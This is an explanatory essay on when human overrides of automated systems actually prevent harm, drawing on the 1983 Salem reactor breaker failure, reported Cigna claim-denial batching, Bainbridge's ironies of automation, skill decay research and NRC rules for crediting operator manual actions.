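# When a human override is a working safety mechanism and when it only assigns responsibility

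## What an override is and the conditions it needs to work

An override is a control that lets a person take over from, correct or stop an automatic system. Reactors, aircraft, cars and factory machines have them. So do many computer systems that sort claims or applications, where the override is usually a person's power to reject the computer's proposal. Designers keep these controls because automation sometimes fails, and in many fields the law requires them. Some overrides prevent accidents, while others change little except who can be held responsible afterwards, and the two kinds can look the same from outside.

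On 25 February 1983 the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey was starting up, at 12% of full power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a shutdown signal. The signal should have opened two circuit breakers that carried the current holding up the control rods. Opening either breaker would have dropped the rods into the core and shut the reactor down, but both stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the event by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The manual control worked because it did not depend on the part that had failed. The automatic signal went only to an "undervoltage" attachment on each breaker, and the attachment's latch had jammed. The manual signal also went to a separate coil that could open the breaker by itself, according to the NRC's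 *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but operators saw the water levels dropping and acted within about 3 seconds of the automatic signal, so fast that investigators missed the failure.

A doctor's signature on an insurance denial is also nominally an override. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, a program called PxDx flags claims in which the test does not match the diagnosis. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from internal documents and interviews with former staff that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One patient appealed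 the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple sorting technology and maintains that medical directors do review claims whose codes fail to match. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the system go ahead and dismissed other claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A ruling at that stage does not settle the merits, as Courthouse News pointed out, so the example holds only if ProPublica's description is right.

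Both arrangements put a trained person in a position to change what a machine does. The Salem switch was an affordance, which here means a control that the person assigned to it can actually use in time to change the outcome. By ProPublica's account, the Cigna signature was a prop, an override that hardly changes outcomes but lets others say the operator had the option to act.

### From Gibson's affordance to Gaver's false affordance

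*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the psychologist James Gibson's 1979 book on visual perception, uses "affordance", a noun he made up, for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same stool can be a seat for one and not for the other. Similarly, nobody can tell from the control panel alone whether a manual control is an affordance, because the answer depends on who is sitting in front of it. Gibson also saw that appearances can mislead, as when someone mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it.

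Designers took the word "affordance" from Donald Norman's 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* and came to use it less precisely. Norman took the blame for this in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (1999), where he said he had been "really talking about perceived affordances", meaning what a user believes to be possible. That can differ from what is actually possible. For instance, anyone can touch an ordinary computer screen, but nothing happens unless the screen has a touch sensor.

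Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, separates what a person can do with an object from the information that suggests it. Gaver calls a possible action a perceptible affordance if something shows that it is possible, and a hidden affordance if nothing does. A false affordance is a control that looks usable but isn't. Gaver's example is an upright handle on a locked door, which suggests pulling. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, object that only the information is false in such a case, because there is no affordance. They are right about the wording, though Gaver's term is still used.

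A prop resembles a false affordance, but while the locked door misleads the person who pulls the handle, a prop need not mislead its operator. A former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica "We literally click and submit" evidently had no illusions about the review. A prop is likely to mislead people outside the review, such as the patient who reads the signature or a regulator who asks whether a doctor was involved.

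McGrenere and Ho also argue that affordances come in degrees, which applies to overrides too. Gibson wrote as if a stair were either climbable or not. They cite measurements by the psychologist William Warren, who divided the height of a step by the length of the climber's leg. He found one ratio at which climbing takes the least energy and a higher one beyond which a person can no longer climb on two legs. People can climb the stairs between those points with more or less trouble. St. Amant's *Planning and user interface affordances* also treats affordance as relative, defining it through the cost of an action, which can include time, difficulty and the chance of failure. Affordance and prop are likewise two ends of a scale, and many real overrides are somewhere in the middle.

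A control's place on that scale does not depend on what anyone intended. In the 1960s, New York City began fitting push buttons for pedestrians where quiet side streets met main roads, and pressing one brought the walk signal. As traffic grew and computers took over the timing of the lights, the city disconnected most of the buttons by the late 1980s. *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* (Luo, 2004) reported that more than 2,500 of the remaining 3,250 did nothing, and that the signs telling people to push them were still up because removal would have cost about $1 million. Nobody had set out to fool pedestrians. Similarly, the US lift industry phased out working door-close buttons after a 1990 disability law required doors to stay open long enough for people on crutches, though door-open buttons still work, as CBS News reported in *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't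 Actually Work*.

A walk button that doesn't work does little harm, since the walk signal comes anyway. The psychologist Ellen Langer, who pioneered research on the "illusion of control", says in CNN's *Illusion of control* that such buttons still have a psychological effect. In safety work, this illusion is more harmful. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed supervision of AI systems can create it by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

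### The five conditions

Once the automation has failed, an override prevents harm only if five conditions hold.

1. The person notices the need. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A fault in the tenth uneventful hour may go unseen.
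2. There is time to act. A doctor with 1.2 seconds for a claim cannot read the patient's record, however able the doctor is.
3. The person has the skill. A pilot who has not landed by hand for a long time may spot the autopilot's fault at once and still land badly, because of skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use.
4. The person has the authority. If a machine operator sees a hazard but must telephone a supervisor before stopping the line, the supervisor holds the override and the operator is only a lookout.
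5. The control takes effect. Had the designers at Salem wired the manual signal to the undervoltage attachment alone, the jammed latch would have defeated the operators as well.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for human oversight, the legal and organisational duty to have people monitor an AI system and step in when needed. The overseer needs causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power covers most of authority and a working control, and they call cases such as a malfunctioning stop button "pseudo-options". Knowledge covers noticing the need and part of skill. Time is not a separate condition, although a lack of it can defeat all the others. Fitting intentions have no counterpart among our five conditions, which assume that the person wants to prevent the harm. That assumption is safe for a pilot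 but less safe for an employee whose employer tracks speed. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their cases.

### The rescue probability

The rescue probability is the chance that the person prevents the harm, given that the automation has failed. Since all five conditions must hold, it is a product:

R = P(notices) × P(time) × P(skill) × P(authority) × P(control takes effect)

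Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. P(time), for example, is the chance that enough time remains once the person has noticed the failure. Suppose that people notice half of all failures, and that half of all failures leave enough time to act. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.25, but the true chance of both is 0.5 if people notice only the slow failures, which leave enough time, and zero if they notice only the sudden ones, which do not. Rates from separate studies of attention and reaction time therefore cannot be multiplied unless the studies concern the same kind of failure.

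With each of the five factors at 0.9, R is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, so the system fails in about four cases out of ten. If skill drops to 0.23 and the rest stay at 0.9, R falls to 0.15. Perfecting everything else, including the alarm and the wiring, would then raise R only to 0.23, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor.

An override with a low rescue probability can be worse than none, because people sometimes use overrides when they shouldn't. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people also overrule accurate outputs, and Gaube and colleagues that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. The net benefit of an override is the number of accidents it prevents minus the number it causes.

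Suppose, purely for illustration, that an automatic system fails once in 10,000 operations and that every failure causes an accident unless the operator steps in. Suppose also that once in 50,000 operations an operator intervenes wrongly and causes an accident of equal severity. Over 100,000 operations this gives:

| Override | Accidents prevented | Accidents caused | Accidents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
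| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rescue probability 0.59 | 5.9 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Rescue probability 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

The override prevents a net of about four accidents at 0.59 but adds half an accident at 0.15. It breaks even at 0.2, which is the rate of wrong interventions (2) divided by the rate of automation failures (10).

The break-even point also moves when the automation improves. If the system failed only once in 50,000 operations and operators kept making wrong interventions at the old rate, even an operator who rescued every failure would only break even. An override can therefore go from useful to harmful with no change in the control or the person using it. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether wrong interventions also become rarer, which they may well do if a more reliable machine gives people fewer reasons to distrust it.

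### The removal test

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The natural way to assess an override is therefore to compare the same system with and without it, and ask whether removing it would change the accident rate or only the account of who was responsible.

The NRC's analysis of Salem allows a rough estimate of how much the manual shutdown control reduced the risk. Its analysts put the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each of the two February events, assuming a 0.1 chance that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand. That 0.1 is a factor in every accident sequence behind the estimate. Without a manual control it would be 1, and the estimate would rise tenfold, to about 0.023. The 0.1 is a default modelling assumption that nobody measured at Salem, but the control would still have a large effect even if the chance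 of failure were much higher.

If ProPublica's account of the Cigna case is right, removing the doctor's signature would not have changed which claims were denied. The insurer would only have lost the ability to say that a doctor had made the decision. Similarly, removing New York's 2,500 nonworking crosswalk buttons would not change the signals. At the other 750 buttons, the walk signal comes on only when someone presses the button or a car trips a sensor.

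Removing a control can change what everyone else does, which complicates the test. After the 1983 failures, engineers reconfigured the protection system at Salem so that the automatic signal also drove the second coil. This made the manual switch somewhat less important, because the automatic system could now get past a jammed undervoltage latch on its own. Engineers who could never rely on the operators might have wired it that way from the start. So it matters whether the test compares the existing machine with the same machine minus the switch, or with the machine people would have built without one. The test is also hard to run, because serious accidents are rare and few operators would agree to remove a safety control to see what happens. Most of the available evidence therefore bears on the five conditions one at a time.

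People who accept all of this still have two disputes about what to do with a weak override. The first is about safety. If operators have lost the skill to use the override, an organisation can keep the control and make them practise, or it can refuse to count their action as protection until they have shown they can perform it.

The other dispute is about responsibility. Some people want a named human in charge of a machine even if that person will seldom prevent an accident, because somebody has to answer for the result. Critics reply that this creates what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Sterz and colleagues link the two disputes closely. They hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, and that an overseer needs all three to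 be effective. On their view, an overseer who lacks the power to prevent a harm is therefore not to blame for it either. Overseers may also feel less responsible when they lack control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. An employer or a court looking for someone to hold accountable may judge that link differently.

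## The view that a manual control should be kept and practised

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic case for keeping a manual control and practising its use. The paper is mainly about process industries such as power generation. Bainbridge uses "irony" for circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. Her main irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person left in charge of it.

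### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate", which can be an arbitrary set that nobody has planned how to support. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that whoever takes over should have more skill and a lighter workload than average.

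Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. Experienced operators move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot in both directions. The fine timing fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine "may now be an inexperienced one". They can't easily tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault or from their own last correction, and having to correct their own corrections adds to their work. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had built up under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have them.

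Later research supports the claim that unused skills decay. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 53 articles and found substantial losses. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) analysed 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. These are averages over many kinds of task, and the rate may depend on the task and its complexity, so they don't establish how often operators in a particular control room should practise.

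An operator who has only been watching lacks a current picture of the process. This picture, which Bainbridge calls "working storage", contains the predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the plant, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with a much less complete picture.

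Finally, people are bad at watching reliable machines. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

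The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific in the 1980s, one of its four engines lost power, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections. When it reached its limit, it switched itself off, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots understood what was happening. They regained control and landed the damaged plane. Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, uses the case in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) to show how well Bainbridge's account fits real accidents.

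Another of Strauch's cases matches her description of the rusty operator. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering, raised the limit on how far it could turn the ship, and left the bridge. As the turns grew sharper, the second mate switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

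But more practice at steering may not have helped the second mate, who did not know what settings the captains had chosen. Investigators blamed those settings and poor training in how to use the navigation system. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because a takeover that works seldom leads to an investigation. They show that Bainbridge's mechanism can operate, but not how often practice would have changed the result.

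### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge defends only some manual controls. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she thinks it should be automatic. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. When failures develop slightly more slowly, operators can "buy time" with well-practised responses that need little thought.

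She suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift to keep up their manual skill. "If this suggestion is laughable", she adds, "then simulator practice must be provided." A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

Bainbridge also points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave. She concludes that training for such extreme situations has to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so the operator has to fill in the rest. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing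 that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although both would fail without it.

Practice doesn't solve all the problems she lists. Running the plant by hand yesterday doesn't help an operator know its state today, and probably doesn't make them better at watching a screen where little happens. For those problems she proposes better displays and alarms, including "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Practice mostly raises the skill factor in the rescue probability and does little about failures that operators never notice.

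### Practice as part of the control

Later writers extended the argument to other technologies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) concludes that the more people depend on technology, the more they need "highly-skilled, well-trained, well-practised people" as a last line of defence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to people who oversee AI agents.

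The conclusion that a manual control should be kept and practised makes most sense if the override includes the operator as well as the switch. A factory with a backup pump has to service it, because otherwise the pump may seize and fail when it is needed. On this view, the operator's skill also deteriorates over time, and an organisation that maintains the switch but not the skill is maintaining only half of the override.

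Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that people who check work for errors need a reserve of skill before a failure, because training that begins afterwards can't improve the decisions they make before it takes effect. If checkers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required level to stay at or above it for all four monthly decisions. The loss rate is hypothetical, but the same calculation works with a measured one.

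Nuclear regulators already require some of this upkeep. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Aviation has similar recency requirements, which allow people to keep doing a task only if they have done it within a set period. Ordinary shifts on a plant that runs well give little practice at emergencies, so the nuclear rules also require operators to practise specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year.

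Practice can also show whether the control itself still works. In a chapter on the history of its automation, Google warns that people assume they can still do by hand what a system now does for them. Over time this stops being true, partly because the functions they would need no longer exist. Google's engineers recommend regular drills because people lose fluency, but a drill would also reveal a missing function before it was needed in an emergency.

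### Risk, cost and diminishing returns

One objection is that practice on live operations is dangerous, since the person may make mistakes that the machine would not. The size of this risk depends on how much practice people need. In the invented example from the previous section, raising the rescue probability from 0.15 to 0.59 prevented 4.4 more accidents per 100,000 operations. If operators could achieve that by doing one operation in a hundred by hand, practice would prevent more accidents than it caused unless more than about 4 in every 1,000 of those manual operations ended in an accident. Operators can also practise in quiet conditions, with the automation still available to take back control.

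Where even that is too risky, they can use a simulator, but simulator training can become routine. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which spilled more oil. According to Strauch, their simulator sessions had become so routine that they were unprepared for the real event.

Practice also costs money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers. Each task the firm gives to a worker lowers output now, and the benefit comes only if the AI fails later. A firm that considers only the present therefore gives these workers no practice. Strauch notes that training likewise costs money and brings in no revenue, and that the airline in a 2013 crash at San Francisco discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally.

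Defenders of practice can reply that the same is true of all maintenance, because skipping it saves money now and causes harm later. Practice may also cost fairly little. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* and concluded that even minor refreshers slow the decay of complex mental skills. Unlike a pump, however, a trained worker can leave for a competitor. That weakens each firm's reason to pay for practice and is an argument for rules that bind the whole industry.

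The objection about reliability is harder to answer. If the machine in the invented example failed a tenth as often, the same improvement in skill would prevent 0.44 accidents instead of 4.4, and the practice would cost just as much. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". She may well be right, but needing more training does not make each hour of it more valuable.

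Singh and colleagues' model shows both effects. Workers in it learn from the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. The share of work in which they must stay involved to keep their skill constant is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of loss. With φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, which the paper uses in one of its examples, h is 0.63 when the AI fails 35% of the time. When it fails 1% of the time, h rises to 0.98, so that workers would have to take part in nearly everything, which removes most of the point of automating.

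*The Institutional Window* (2026) calls this the "reliability paradox" and examines the assumption that people learn only from failures. If they learned just as much from checking the AI's correct answers, h would be γ/(φ + γ), or 0.375 in this example, however reliable the AI was. The paper suggests that they learn much less because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a good argument for simulators, which can produce as many failures as the trainer wants, so an organisation can maintain the skill without doing most of the work by hand, at least for the failures it knows how to simulate.

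Scheduled practice does not make real failures more frequent, though, so the return still falls. In Gan and Gan's simulations, an organisation that pays for all the harm from missed errors chooses how much practice to keep. With the weakest automated checker it keeps a lot, and its people catch 75% of errors when the checker first breaks down. With the best checker it keeps none, and they catch 21.5%. The organisation with the best checker is still safer overall, missing 8.8% of errors over a long period, against 15% with the weakest.

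Adding practice to the good machine would make it safer still, but whether that is worth the money depends on what happens during a breakdown. Gan and Gan's averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the machine works. The case for practice is stronger if the same event both disables the machine and creates errors, or if one missed error could be catastrophic. It is also stronger when nobody knows how often the machine will fail, because a minimum standard of human skill can be set without knowing that. In the simulation, requiring people to catch at least half of the errors during any breakdown raised costs by about 15% with the best machine and did not raise them with the other two.

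### What would count against the view

If this view is right, practised operators should rescue the system more often than unpractised ones, including in failures they have not rehearsed. Unrehearsed failures matter because engineers who understand a failure well enough to design a rehearsal for it can often automate the response. If practice helped only with rehearsed failures, there would be much less reason to keep a human operator.

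*Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, 2010) suggests that the type of practice matters. Forty technical students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and deal with five faults, then took tests over the next six weeks. Students who had drilled the faults repeatedly were best at diagnosing those same faults. The training that helped with new faults shifted students' attention between parts of the task and stopped the simulation to ask them what was going on. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies and counts against simple repetition. But every group was trained, so the experiment can't show how practised people compare with unpractised ones.

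Comparing operators who happen to practise with those who don't would also mislead if the keener or more able ones practise more. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order, then taking it away to test their unaided skill. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If skill held steady even though people practised less, it would decay too little in that task to justify regular practice. The tests would also have to measure skill separately from the other conditions for a rescue, because practised and unpractised operators will do equally badly in a failure that neither group notices.

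## The view that a human action should count only when it has been demonstrated

Bainbridge would keep manual controls and have operators practise using them. Many safety engineers also want proof that a human action works before a safety analysis counts it as protection. They think that if nobody can show this, the designer should automate the task or remove the hazard. An action that the analysis may count is called a credited action. Operators usually have many other controls and may well use them in an emergency, but the analysis has to show that the system is safe enough without them.

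### Credited actions in nuclear power

For US reactors, the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), compares the time available for an action with the time an operator needs, and sets the minimum that a design must allow. If the plant can't allow that much, designers must automate the action or change the plant. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these limits as conservative and meant for the early stages of design, so real operators should usually be faster. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track the times.

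The time available runs from the first sign that someone must act until acting no longer helps. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, getting to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked. Designers can often lengthen the time available. At one US reactor, operators must take more than 10 manual steps to switch the emergency cooling to a new source of water. They start when an alarm shows that the tank is running low, and the designers set the alarm level to leave them time, according to the NRC. In the UK, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, uses the design assumption that safety systems should cope without the operators for the first 30 minutes.

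The fullest set of criteria came out of a dispute about fire protection. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that should have backed each other up. The NRC responded in 1980 with a rule requiring plants to separate such cables, for example with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s a common barrier material, Thermo-Lag, turned out not to last as long as the rule required. Inspectors later found that some plants, instead of replacing it or moving the cables, were relying on operators to go out during a fire and work valves and breakers by hand, which the NRC had not approved. When the NRC objected in 2002, an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread.

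An operator with a written procedure costs much less than a fire barrier, so a plant has a reason to claim that the operator is just as good. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), known as NUREG-1852, sets out how the agency's reviewers should judge such claims. It treats an action as feasible if a crew succeeds once in three attempts, but as reliable only if different crews can repeat it, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions of a real fire.

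Most of the criteria match the five conditions for a working override:

- Operators need indications that show the need for the action and confirm that it worked. These have to survive the fire, and operators should be able to check a suspect reading against another source.
- They need enough time, including a margin for delays that a demonstration can't reproduce, such as a stiff valve wheel, a locked door or hoses across the floor.
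- They need written procedures and training, including practice in breathing apparatus if they would have to wear it.
- The equipment must still work and the operators must be able to reach it. The NRC generally gives no credit for an action in a place exposed to the fire, or where smoke could seriously reduce visibility.

The staffing criterion adds the requirement that the person be free to act, which is only implicit in the five conditions. For example, someone who would be fighting the fire can't also be the person who closes the valve.

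Finally, the plant has to demonstrate the action, and the NRC doesn't want the plant to rely on it until then. A randomly chosen crew is timed carrying it out, from the first indication to the final check. The plant may not pick its most recently trained crew or lay the tools out beforehand. After that, simple actions need only regular training, while complex ones need repeat demonstrations. If the crew fails, the plant can change the action and try again, for instance by adding people or storing equipment closer to where it is used. It may also be able to show that its estimate of the time available was too pessimistic. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment another way, such as with a fire barrier.

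Demonstrating an action takes work, and one US plant's evaluation of its actions, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and estimates of how fast the smoke detectors respond. NRC (2016) guidance on manual actions more generally is stricter about who takes part. At an operating plant, every crew must perform the action in a realistic simulator, and the slowest crew must finish in time with the margin included. If no manual strategy succeeds, the plant should consider automation.

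### A worked example with a time margin

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much longer an action might take in a real fire than in a demonstration. In one of their scenarios, a fire threatens the system that supplies cooling water to other equipment. Two operators have to secure the backup half of that system, with help from the control room. The demonstrated times are the panel's assumptions.

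| Step | Demonstrated time (minutes) | Experts' estimates for a real fire (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 3–5 |
| Travel to the equipment and check the radios | 4 | 4–7 |
| Start the backup system from the control room | 1 | 1–2 |
| Cut power to three valves so that they stay in position | 3 | 4.5–6 |
| Close another valve by hand | 4 | 5–14 |
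| Disconnect the threatened pump | 3 | 3–7 |
| Check the result | 1 | 1–2 |
| Total | 24 | 28–46 |

The totals in the last column come from the fastest and slowest individual experts, so they differ from the sums of the ranges above them. The experts disagreed most about the valve that an operator closes by hand, in a room where sprinklers may have left water on the floor.

Suppose the plant calculates that the cooling system will fail after 40 minutes. The action is feasible based on the demonstrated time of 24 minutes, but one of the six experts expected it to take 46. In a harder version, the fire has already closed three of the valves and an operator has to reopen them. The demonstrated time for this version was 32 minutes, and the experts' estimates ranged from 43 to 60.

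After reviewing these cases, the panel recommended having at least twice the demonstrated time available, partly so that operators could correct their own mistakes. The first scenario would then need 48 minutes, and a plant with only 40 would have to speed up the action or protect the cables. The NRC published the exercise as an illustration and does not require a factor of two. The factor rests on six people's judgement of invented scenarios, and the NRC mentions evidence that operators can be too optimistic about how fast they will act. Still, stating a margin and arguing about its size is better than assuming the demonstrated time would be enough in a real fire.

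### Alarms and emergency stops

Chemical plants often use a simpler method, layer-of-protection analysis, which puts a number on what the operator contributes. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply this by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If a reactor vessel loses its cooling once in 10 years and its relief system fails one time in 100, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If an operator's response to an alarm also counts as a safeguard, and fails one time in 10, the figure becomes once in 10,000 years.

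The usual credit for a person responding to an alarm is a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes one failure in 10. In its 2001 handbook on the method, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, used this figure for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal and 10 minutes to respond. Many companies want more time if someone has to walk to a valve.

The response must also be independent of whatever failed. If a broken level sensor lets a tank overfill, an alarm that uses the same sensor will stay silent, and the operator's skill makes no difference. The manual switch at Salem was independent in this way. Similarly, analysts are reluctant to count two responses by one operator as two safeguards, because an operator who is busy or has misunderstood the situation may well miss both alarms.

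ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, treats an emergency stop as a complementary measure, which a manufacturer may add to guards and other safeguards but may not use instead of them. A light curtain on a power press stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam. An emergency stop does nothing until someone has seen the hand and pressed the button, and by then the press may have closed. The button is still worth having, even if engineers don't count on it, because it can limit an injury or stop a fault that the guards don't cover.

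### What a drill can prove

Even a perfect record in drills proves less than it might seem to. If an operator fails with probability p each time, and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills in a row without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
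|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

After thirty realistic drills without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. That is roughly enough to support the tenfold credit for an alarm response, which takes 29 drills. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299. A plant with six crews that each ran one drill a quarter would complete 29 in a little over a year, but 299 would take more than 12 years. By then many of the operators would have left and the plant would have changed, so the early drills would be weak evidence about the people then on shift. If one of the 30 drills failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

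By this measure, a single demonstration shows almost nothing about reliability, which is why the NRC also wants a time margin. The crews' completion times are more informative than whether they passed. Suppose the typical crew takes 24 minutes, 48 are available, and completion times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow results. If a crew one standard deviation slower than typical takes 35% longer, about 1% of attempts will run out of time. If it takes 65% longer, about 8% will. Timing a few different crews helps to show which spread is more realistic, but the estimate still depends on the assumed shape of the tail and leaves out crews that quickly do the wrong thing.

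All of these figures assume that the drills resemble real failures. Announced drills don't, because the operators know that something is about to happen. Their chance of noticing the failure, which is the first factor in the rescue probability, is then close to 1, so the drill measures only the later factors. A crew that succeeds in 95% of announced drills but notices only 60% of real failures has a rescue probability of at most 0.57, and more announced drills won't reveal this. Drills should therefore be unannounced where that is safe. Where a surprise could cause an accident, trainers can use a simulator and hide the fault in a long, uneventful session.

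A person whose job is to check results needs a different kind of test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over from a failed AI system, from error detection, in which the person spots a bad output and decides whether to overrule it. A timed drill suits handover. To test error detection, an organisation can plant known errors among ordinary cases, keep them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer stops. It also has to count how often the reviewer rejects good outputs, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

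Drills should also include faults that the operators have not rehearsed. In Burkolter and colleagues' experiment, a test of only familiar faults would have favoured the students who had drilled them, without showing how they would cope with other faults. Trainers can avoid this by drawing faults at random from a large pool that the operators have not seen. Thirty successes are then evidence about the whole pool, though not about faults outside it.

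### Designing the operator out

On this view, if no demonstration succeeds, designers should build a system that doesn't need the person. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, made that choice after lending employees cars that drove themselves on motorways in about 2012 and 2013. The employees had agreed to watch the road and be ready to take over, but cameras showed some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones at speed. The developers dropped the feature and worked towards a car that would need no driver, and in 2014 they showed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

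This observation covered one company's staff, had no control group, and doesn't give a failure rate for drivers in general, which takeover experiments measure better. The developers didn't need a precise rate, because their safety argument required a driver who was nearly always ready, and a few sleeping drivers were enough to undermine it. More driving practice would not have helped, because the drivers had failed the first of the five conditions. Other manufacturers have kept the driver as a fallback, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for both kinds of car.

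Regulators have been less willing to force that choice on existing plants. In 1982 NRC staff considered making US reactors automate many of the actions that operators took in an emergency. They assumed that trained operators under high stress would fail about once in 100 attempts and automatic controls about once in 10,000. The work would cost about $72 million across 143 plants, but the staff warned that a more specific analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. *NRC's Item B-17* records that they eventually closed the issue without new requirements, on the grounds that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with it.

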